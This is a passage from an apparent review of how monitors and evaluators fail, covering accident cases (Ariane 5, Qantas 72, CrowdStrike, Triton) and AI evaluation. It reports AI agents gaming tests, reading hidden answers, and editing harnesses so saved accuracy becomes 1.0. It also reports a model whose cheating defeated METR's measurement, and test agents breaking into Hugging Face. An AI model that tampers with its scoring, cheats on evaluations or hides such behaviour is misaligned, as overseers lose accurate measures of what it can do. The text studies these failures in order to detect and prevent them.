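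Isolating the scorer ensures that work passes only if it meets the test's conditions. The person who writes the test still has to choose conditions that can be met only by doing the task. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction in theory, since their remedies remove the incentive to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward function. If the delivery robot's scorer awards full marks whenever somebody taps the screen, moving the scorer to a locked server won't stop the robot from giving parcels to the wrong people.

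Attackers exploited weak tests in 34 of the 180 tasks. In 20 of those, only the attacker that had read the grading code succeeded. Keeping the code secret might therefore delay such attacks, but the tests would still accept bad work. An ordinary agent could also pass a weak test by accident and receive credit for a program that doesn't work.

Test writers can add more inputs, check more of the result, and draw some inputs at random. SplitBench derives its random inputs from a secret number that the operator chooses for each run, but it uses them only where the original test did. Public answers are harder to deal with because a model may have seen them in training. To prevent this, a benchmark has to keep some questions unpublished.

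Even a test with many good inputs checks only results. In three of the attacks, the submitted code produced the Oracle's expected results without containing the feature the task required. Hiding the stored answers didn't help, because the attacker could work out the expected results from the task and the grading code. Zheng and colleagues found the same gap in their formal model of an evaluation.

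### Auditing the record afterwards

Reading the submitted code and the record of an agent's work may reveal cheating that a test of results can't detect. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another AI agent does this reading. The agent being tested has 12 or 24 hours to build an agent that solves problems in mathematics, science, programming or command-line work. It can test the agent it builds on practice questions, but the final score comes from hidden ones. A separate environment holds the answers to both sets.

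The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, reads the code, logs and scores of each finished run and classifies the run as clean, suspicious or cheating, with evidence. It looks for problems such as stored answers, use of a forbidden model, and interference with the scoring. Its instructions forbid it to change any files.

To test the auditor, the researchers needed runs that contained cheating. When they asked models directly to attack the benchmark, the models nearly always refused. The researchers therefore withheld the access key that the second agent needed to use a language model, which made it very hard to succeed honestly. In eight trials, seven agents broke the rules and one still produced valid work. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight.

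Eight cases are too few to establish how reliable the auditor is. At the 95% confidence level, its true error rate could be as high as 31%. Only one of the eight cases was honest, so the trials provide almost no information about false accusations. Heavy pressure may also have made the cheating unusually easy to recognise.

The auditor flagged five of the 117 ordinary runs, and Lu and colleagues report that none of the five had an inflated final score. While they were developing the benchmark, however, one agent obtained all 591 practice questions in the science section, with their answers, from the evaluation service's replies, even though the service ran in a separate environment. The attack did not raise the final score because the hidden test used different questions.

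At least four of the five flagged runs used models from OpenAI and Google. The auditor, an Anthropic model, also judged runs by Anthropic models, including its own version. The Anthropic models may have cheated less, or the auditor may have been worse at recognising cheating that resembled what it would do itself. A second auditor from another company, or a person reading a random sample of the clean runs, could help show which explanation is right.

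An auditor also depends on records that the agent may have written. Houlamy and colleagues point out that an agent could mislead a monitor that reads its transcript. SplitBench therefore keeps its own record of every request the agent sends to its language model, stored where the agent cannot change it. The researchers recommend that an auditor's findings go to a person for a decision and never change a verdict automatically.

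## Deployed systems: accidents and attacks that disabled the monitoring

Deployed monitors fail in ways that no experimenter chose, and the most detailed evidence about these failures comes from accident investigations. Investigators can often establish exactly which check failed and why, using recorded data, recovered equipment and access to the designers.

### Ariane 5: two units with the same error

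On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its flight path about 37 seconds after main-engine ignition, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board chaired by Lions traced the loss to the units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement.

The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer was supposed to switch to the backup if it detected that the active unit had failed. Each unit also checked itself. When its program met an error it could not handle, the unit reported a failure, stored the details in memory and shut down its processor. Shutting down is sensible after a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably not have the same fault.

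This error came from a software routine that aligns the unit before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer served any purpose. On the older Ariane 4, keeping it running had let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

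The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit's output contained a diagnostic pattern, which the computer read as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke up the rocket.

The self-check detected a real error but treated a design mistake as a hardware fault, so it switched off two healthy units. An identical backup does not protect against this kind of common-cause failure.

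Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause the error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor within its 80% workload limit, and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

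According to Lions, a ground test would have exposed the fault. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. Later tests of the whole flight control system could also have exposed the fault, but they used software models in place of the two units, partly because the units were considered already qualified. A model reproduces only the behaviour its author put into it, so these tests could not reveal an unknown error. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

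The board made 14 recommendations and wanted most of them carried out before the next flight. They included switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, adding trajectory data to the test requirements, and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. The board also preferred to assume that software was faulty until shown to be correct, the reverse of the project's practice.

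Another recommendation was that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data. That might well have saved this rocket, since the units could still have estimated its attitude. As a general rule, though, it is risky because a faulty sensor that keeps transmitting may send wrong data marked as valid, as a unit on an Australian airliner did twelve years later.

### Qantas flight 72: a filter with a gap of one moment

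On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet, and did so again less than three minutes later. The first movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes the accident to a faulty measuring unit combined with a gap in the check that should have filtered out its errors.

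The aircraft has three such units. Among other things, they report the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down. A falsely high reading can also make the computers push the nose down.

To prevent that, the computers compared all three readings, although they normally used only the average of the first two to steer. If either of those two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted longer than one second, they ignored the unit that supplied the reading for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from the first two sensors without comparing them with the third, because the aircraft could not rely on an old value any longer while manoeuvring.

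Airbus used simulations to reconstruct how two short spikes from the first sensor got past this check.

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | short spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored value) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |

Each spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. The false angle of 26° moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10°. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Airbus had designed the computers to use the average of two sensors because of aerodynamic effects at the sensors' locations. If the computers had used the middle value of all three sensors, one faulty sensor could not have caused this.

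The unit's own tests also failed to detect the bad data, although its maker, Northrop Grumman, had estimated that they would detect 93.5% of all failures. The unit's processor probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, as if it had sent an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. One self-test sent a dummy word of alternating ones and zeros and checked that it came back unchanged. This tested the transmitters and receivers but not the earlier step in which the processor matched values with labels. Like the phantom obstacle injected into a robot's range data, the dummy word could reveal only faults after the point where it entered.

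Another test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, but it would not have run because it needed data that the unit had already marked as invalid. Even if the comparison had run and failed, it would only have sent a message to the maintenance system, without warning the pilots.

Engineers introduced the gap in the computers' check while trying to improve it. The first version, taken from the smaller A320, had no 1.2-second period. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the unit with the correct one. The engineers redesigned the check to deal with this and did not notice the new weakness. Their safety assessment covered a false high angle that would push the nose down, but the only cause they identified was two units failing at the same time. They calculated the probability of this as less than one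 in a billion per flight hour, which may have been correct, but the calculation did not include the failure that happened.

In the ATSB's view, designers could probably have found the weakness by working through every type of input in each mode of the check, especially when the check switches modes. This would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but it is much more practical for a small, recently changed piece of code.

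The pilots had two minutes between the first spikes and the first dive. They could have prevented the dive only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit, and the ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect them to do so. They were receiving many alarms, most of them false, and the one message that would have identified the unit did not appear in time. Airbus issued a procedure for such cases about a week later. When the same fault occurred on another of the airline's A330s that December, the crew switched off the data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive.

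Airbus then replaced the check. The new version has no 1.2-second period, and if a sensor reading from a unit oscillates, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Northrop Grumman first tried comparing the values and labels the unit sent with those it should have sent. This would have addressed the fault directly, but it interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks. The company instead made the dummy-word test stricter, so the unit now stops transmitting after fewer failed tests. This remedy is weaker because the test still does not examine the flight data. It may help, though, since the ATSB thought the test had probably registered a brief problem when the spikes began.

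### Boeing 737 MAX: an alert that most aircraft did not have

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors. An alert called AOA Disagree was meant to warn the pilots when the two readings differed. According to US House of Representatives investigators, quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, this happens only when a sensor is malfunctioning.

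The Boeing 737 MAX was vulnerable to sensor faults because its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, originally acted on the reading of a single sensor. MCAS was one of the main systems involved in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

In a letter requesting a review of the Federal Aviation Administration, members of Congress DeFazio and Larsen state that the alert did not work on more than 80% of 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing explained in 2019 that the display software enabled the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. On all the other aircraft, the pilots had no practical way to notice that the alert was not working.

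Boeing knew about this fault before any accident, which was not true of the manufacturers' knowledge of the faults on Ariane 5 and the A330. According to DeFazio and Larsen, Boeing kept building aircraft with the inoperable alert after discovering the problem, and concealed it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. A simple test for such a fault is to feed the two sensor inputs different angles on an aircraft without the optional indicator and see whether the alert appears. Operators also need to learn the result, because an airline that knew the alert did not work could at least have told its pilots not to rely on it.

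Accounts differ on how much the alert would have helped. DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton (2021) report that Boeing defended itself by saying the fault was not a safety issue and that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had agreed to delay the repair. In 2019, the head of the FAA wrote that the aircraft did not need the alert to meet safety regulations, but that once the approved design included it, it had to work on every aircraft (quoted in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*). The members of Congress wrote that they had raised the matter as a failure of accountability, not because they believed it was a safety issue.

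Indonesia's accident investigators gave the alert more weight, listing its absence among the factors that contributed to the first crash. Their reason was that one of the aircraft's sensors was badly calibrated, and an alert on earlier flights could have led mechanics to it. Such an alert can therefore be valuable even if pilots can do little with it in the air. It still might not have prevented the crash, since the mechanics would have had to find the right sensor and repair it.

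Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States, the FAA required every aircraft to have a working alert and flight control software that compares both sensors before MCAS can act. The second change matters more for safety because it does not depend on a pilot noticing and correctly interpreting a message.

### CrowdStrike: a validator with the wrong definition

A monitor can also damage the system it protects. Falcon, made by the security company CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

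CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the cause. It deserves some caution because it is the company's account of its own mistake, but CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code and published considerable technical detail.

Falcon regularly receives new detection rules, which let it recognise new kinds of attack without a change to the program. Before CrowdStrike releases a rule, a validator checks it against a definition of the data that rules of that type can use. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition listed 21 inputs for this type, but Falcon supplied only 20.

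The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of the new type accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. The validator passed the rule because the definition it checked against listed 21 inputs. On customers' machines, Falcon then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

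The validator had checked the rule against a description of Falcon rather than Falcon itself. The rule and the validator relied on the same wrong description, so their agreement was not evidence that the rule would work. A digital signature or attestation would not have stopped the update either, because CrowdStrike had meant to send that exact file.

Testing also missed the error, because the company's 12 automated test cases for the new type all accepted any value in the 21st field. The rule used for the stress test did too, since it was designed to match every possible value. One test that required a particular value in each field would have exposed the error before February. Running the July rule on a single machine in a laboratory would very probably have exposed it too, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity.

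CrowdStrike changed the process at several points:

- The tool that builds Falcon now checks that the number of inputs matches the definition.
- Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- The tests for each type of rule require a particular value in every field.
- Every new rule goes through testing, even if an earlier rule of the same type has passed.
- New rules go to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if no problem appears, and customers can decide when to receive them.

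This is better than repairing the validator alone, because the later steps still work if an earlier one misses an error. The gradual release is particularly valuable because it can catch faults that nobody predicted, as long as they show up on the first machines.

Some of the changes have drawbacks. A gradual release leaves the last machines to receive a rule exposed for longer to the attack it detects. The length check keeps a machine running, but a rule that Falcon cannot evaluate detects nothing, and unless Falcon reports the problem, this failure will be silent, unlike a crash.

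### Stuxnet and Triton: attacks on what operators and safety systems rely on

In two well-known attacks on industrial plants, intruders set out to defeat the monitoring, which nobody had tried to do in these four accidents. Neither attack has a public investigation report as complete as those on the accidents, and most of what outsiders know comes from security researchers who examined the malicious software.

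Researchers discovered the malicious program Stuxnet in 2010. It had infected controllers at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it damaged centrifuges by changing their speed. Meanwhile, it sent the monitoring system recorded readings from normal operation, so the plant seemed to operators to be running normally.

This is harder to detect than a monitor that has stopped, because heartbeats continue, readings vary naturally, and every value lies within its normal range. Operators need a measurement that does not pass through the infected controllers, such as a separate vibration sensor with its own display. The unusually frequent centrifuge failures were also a sign, but like most outcome measures, they came only after the damage. Microsoft later fixed the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used to spread, and Siemens, which made the controllers, released a tool to find and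 remove it. These measures helped against Stuxnet itself but did not give operators an independent way to check their machines.

The Triton attack of 2017 targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the plant. They monitor conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shut down the process if it becomes dangerous. If intruders alter them, a later fault or attack might cause an explosion that the controllers would otherwise have prevented.

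Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared their results. While the intruders were adding their own code, a comparison between the processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. Engineers investigating the shutdown found the intrusion.

Redundancy worked here, but partly by luck. If the intruders had made the same change correctly on all three processors, the comparison would have shown no difference. The safe shutdown is therefore weak evidence that triple processors protect against attack, but better evidence for designing a controller to stop the plant whenever its processors disagree, whatever the reason.

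The controllers also have a simpler protection, a physical key that blocks changes to their program, but at this plant it was in the position that allows changes. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, afterwards urged its customers to keep the key in the locked position and developed a tool to detect the malicious code. Because software cannot turn the key, it is a good example of tamper resistance, but it protects a plant only if staff lock it again after maintenance.

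### Why no failure rate follows from these cases

All six cases are known because something broke, crashed or stopped. Failures that the monitoring caught rarely lead to an investigation, and without a count of them nobody can calculate how often monitoring fails.

Suppose one plant has 10,000 faults and its monitor catches 99.9% of them, while another has 20 faults and its monitor catches half. If every missed fault causes an accident, each plant has 10 accidents, and their accident reports would look alike even though the first monitor is much more reliable.

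The Qantas investigation shows how such cases can go unreported. The same unit on the same aircraft had failed in the same way on 12 September 2006. It produced false stall warnings for half an hour, the crew switched it off, and the flight continued normally. Maintenance staff tested the system and found nothing wrong, so nobody investigated further. The ATSB considered this reasonable because faults in a single redundant unit are common and usually harmless. Even on the day of the accident, the flight computers filtered out almost all of the many spikes. If they had filtered out every one, the fault would probably have been recorded only in a maintenance log, with no public report.

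Manufacturers' records have a similar gap. According to the ATSB, manufacturers generally hear about a fault only if the airline removes the unit and sends it to them. Airlines record more, but usually by aircraft and type of equipment, not by individual unit. Northrop Grumman could therefore hardly use its own service records to confirm its design estimate of 93.5% for the self-tests. The three known cases of the data fault in 128 million hours of operation may also be an undercount.

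Space projects overlook their successes too. Lions remarks that reviews in a programme as large as Ariane 5 deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. Most people have heard only of the one that the reviews missed, which destroyed the rocket.

It is sometimes possible to estimate a rate for an outcome that is hard to overlook. The ATSB knew of one dive caused by bad data from a single unit in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and an airline would almost certainly have noticed another as violent. But an estimate based on one event is very rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion flight hours to one in 5 million. The estimate also applies only to that design, which Airbus has since replaced.

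Attacks are probably even less visible, because intruders try to avoid leaving a record. People learned of Triton because the plant shut down. A specialist who responded to the attack later reported that it had also caused a shutdown two months earlier, which investigators at the time blamed on an equipment fault. An intruder who altered safety controllers without causing a shutdown might never be counted in the statistics.

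Accident reports can also make failures look easier to prevent than they were. Investigators of Ariane 5, Qantas 72 and the CrowdStrike crash each identified a test or analysis that would, or probably would, have exposed the fault, but by then they knew what to look for. The designers had to choose from a huge number of possible tests, and no report shows how many equally reasonable ones would have found nothing.

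The ATSB recommended that service records for safety-critical units include every reported problem, not just those that led to a unit's removal. Such records would still omit silent failures, but they would let an airline count the faults its monitoring catches and some of those it misses.

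## Deployed systems: faulty and altered evaluators in AI development

The Ariane 5, Qantas and CrowdStrike failures came to light because something broke. When a quality evaluator fails at an AI company, developers get a score that is too high or too low, with no crash to alert them. They may then use that score to choose a model or decide which safeguards it needs.

An evaluator can be wrong because its developers made a mistake, or because something altered it after it was working. Comparing it with a clean copy reveals only the alterations.

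### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. In each of its 500 tasks, a model has to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project. The fix has to pass all of the task's tests, which the model never sees.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out those with unfair tests or unclear instructions. When progress on the benchmark later slowed, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

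They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks, the tests required a detail that the instructions didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. The instructions for one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The other seven had various faults.

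OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any unaudited tasks are faulty. Looking only at failures also tends to miss tests that accept bad work, since models tend to pass those.

The audit also found that memorization could make SWE-bench Verified scores too high, even though unfair tests could make them too low. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting missing from the instructions and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the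 problem for some tasks, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

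An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249, or 34.1%. The engineers formed a first opinion before they saw the automated analysis, so their count is a reasonable check on the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise both figures.

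The reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Such tests may be harder to notice because they leave no rejected solution to examine.

With a pass rate of 80.3%, the best model failed only about 144 tasks, fewer than either count of broken tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 56 of the tasks the agents judged broken and at least 105 of those the engineers did. Tests that accept incomplete work can explain at most about 30 of the 56 passes and 69 of the 105. In the other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models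 copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI has a stake in these audits because tests that reject correct programs lower its models' scores. However, the second audit contradicted advice the company had given earlier in the year. OpenAI also uses such scores in safety decisions, where an unfair test could make a model appear less capable than it is.

### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

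Even a scorer much simpler than a set of software tests can be wrong. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, marks a model's answers to hard mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It believed most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

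The corrected set appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, the changes affected 19 of 50 problems. If the scorer had rejected correct answers to all 19, someone who answered all 50 correctly would have scored 62%.

Relaying Epoch AI's announcement, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. This is plausible because every model that solves a problem loses credit if the answer key is wrong. A faulty benchmark can therefore still be useful for comparing models, but much less useful for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so the problems are not equally secret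 from every company whose models are tested.

People and AI models checked each other's work in all these audits. Human review matters because AI judges often make the same errors, but earlier human vetting had also missed many faults. Examining actual attempts probably helps, because a correct program that fails a test is direct evidence that the test is faulty.

### Where a self-improving agent can alter its evaluation

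Evaluator tampering is a particular risk in *self-improving agents*, which repeatedly edit their own *harness*. The harness is the program that runs an AI model, gives it tools, and often records and scores its results. The system proposes an edit, runs the new version on some tasks, scores it, and chooses which versions to keep. Atinafu and Cohen studied agents that could alter a scorer during a single task. In a self-improving agent, later versions can inherit the alteration.

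Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined such edits. They classify each harmful edit by where in the loop it acts and which obligation it breaks. There are five places:

- Execution loads and runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns the results into scores.
- Selection decides which versions to keep.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
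- Propagation passes versions, records or memory to later rounds.

The table gives their seven obligations, with invented violations for the delivery robot.

| Obligation | What must hold | Violation on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score supports the claim made from it | Trips along empty corridors count as proof of skill in crowds |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log shows a late parcel as on time |
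| Procedural integrity | A calculation follows its rules | The scorer skips the tilt check |
| Access boundaries | An action stays within its permissions | The planner reads a hidden list of test routes |
| Protected files and state | Protected items keep their required contents | The planner rewrites the scoring rule |
| Provenance | A result belongs to the right version and run | Last week's scores appear under today's planner |
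| Completeness | Every required item is present | The average leaves out failed deliveries |

In one of the paper's examples, two lines in a large and mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The evaluation is correct but the saved result is not, so this case belongs under recording and violates representational fidelity.

An auditor can apply both labels by comparing the code before and after the edit, without knowing why the agent made it or whether the agent benefited. This is practical, but it makes *harness tampering* a broader category than evaluator tampering. A careless edit that loses some results counts as harness tampering, even if it lowers the agent's score.

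### A test of auditors with planted edits

Wang and colleagues tested how well AI models could find such edits. They planted edits in recorded changes from three self-improving systems, because real harness changes have no reliable labels and edits written from scratch lack the surrounding code that makes tampering hard to find. GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the planted edits in pairs. Both edits in a pair belonged at the same place and appeared to have the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not succeed just by recognising its style. People checked a sample of the edits.

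In the easier task (1,765 samples), the auditor received the location of an edit and decided whether it was tampering. In the harder task (1,801 samples), it had to search the whole change and list the lines at fault. The table shows six of the ten auditors.

| Auditor | Correct when told where to look | Planted tampering found in a search | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the search test |
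|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The best accuracy, 90.4%, applies only when the auditor already knows where to look, which a developer reviewing a large change usually doesn't. The share of tampering found is not enough to judge an auditor, since the trained Qwen model also flagged four-fifths of the harmless edits.

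The auditors were much worse at identifying the type of tampering. In the easier task, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the place in the loop for 47.6% of the tampered edits and the obligation for 49.5%, with missed edits counted as wrong. Such an auditor can direct a person to suspicious code, but the person still has to work out what the code does.

### What the auditor flagged in published runs

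The researchers then used Luna, the cheap auditor, on material released by the developers of five systems. ADAS designs new agents in code, and AFlow searches for better sequences of steps. DGM keeps a growing pool of coding agents, while HyperAgents also changes the procedure that improves its agents. ScientistOne does research and does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can edit their workspace.

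| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Most common place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

An iteration is one round of improvement. The last column is less reliable than the others because Luna correctly located only about 54% of the tampering it found among the planted edits, and AFlow's 38% is about 8 of only 21 findings.

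Many of the flagged edits lasted through later versions of the agents. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of the final best agent in each run and counted the findings still present in its code. These agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents, 3.5 in DGM, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In the two systems with runs of 80 to 100 iterations, some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end.

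An edit that inflates the score could last because selection favours it, but harmless code that Luna flagged by mistake could last just as long because nothing in the loop would remove it. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by undoing a flagged edit and rerunning the agent under a clean scorer.

### Why the shares cannot simply be corrected

Luna's error rates are known from the planted edits, so it is tempting to use them to correct the shares in the table. If the rates applied to whole iterations, the flagged share would combine correct findings with false alarms, and the true share would be

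(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For ADAS, this gives (84.6 − 6.3) / (74.9 − 6.3), or 114%, which is impossible. For AFlow, it gives a believable 17%, but the calculation is just as unsound.

One reason is that the error rates are per edit, while the shares are per iteration. An iteration can contain many edits, and one false alarm is enough to flag it. If an iteration has ten harmless edits and Luna independently flags each with a probability of 6.3%, it has a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Several tampered edits also raise the chance of a correct flag. With two, Luna would find at least one about 94% of the time. The correction therefore depends on how many harmless and tampered edits an iteration contains, which varies between systems.

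The planted harmless edits were also designed to resemble tampering, so Luna may give fewer false alarms on normal code. The test counted false alarms only on these edits, so it provides no false-alarm rate for the rest of the code, which is most of what an auditor reads in practice. Luna may also detect tampering by other models less often, because the planted tampering was written by GPT 5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, and may have been easier for Luna to recognise.

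Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but checking only flagged iterations can't show how many cases Luna missed. A better estimate would need people to label random iterations from each system, including some that Luna had passed. Until then, the figures from 18.3% to 84.6% are best read as the share of iterations that one auditor would flag for human review. They are good evidence that self-improving agents often make questionable changes to their harnesses, but not of exactly how often they do so or which system is worst.

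### One model with three time horizons

A model can also spoil a measurement without editing the scorer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

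The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On its standard harness, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model obtained hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

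| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if those attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which this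 rate crosses 50%, so the choice of rule can change it.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counted as success. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions and the harness, so the same model could get a different result in another setup.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so its own measurement added little support. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the text. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

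METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. It would be more worried if a future model appeared to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to hide it. This concern is reasonable, because a fall in detected cheating could mean either a more honest model or a less effective detector.

### The July 2026 attack and the scorer that agents misunderstood

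In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to use a known software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products.

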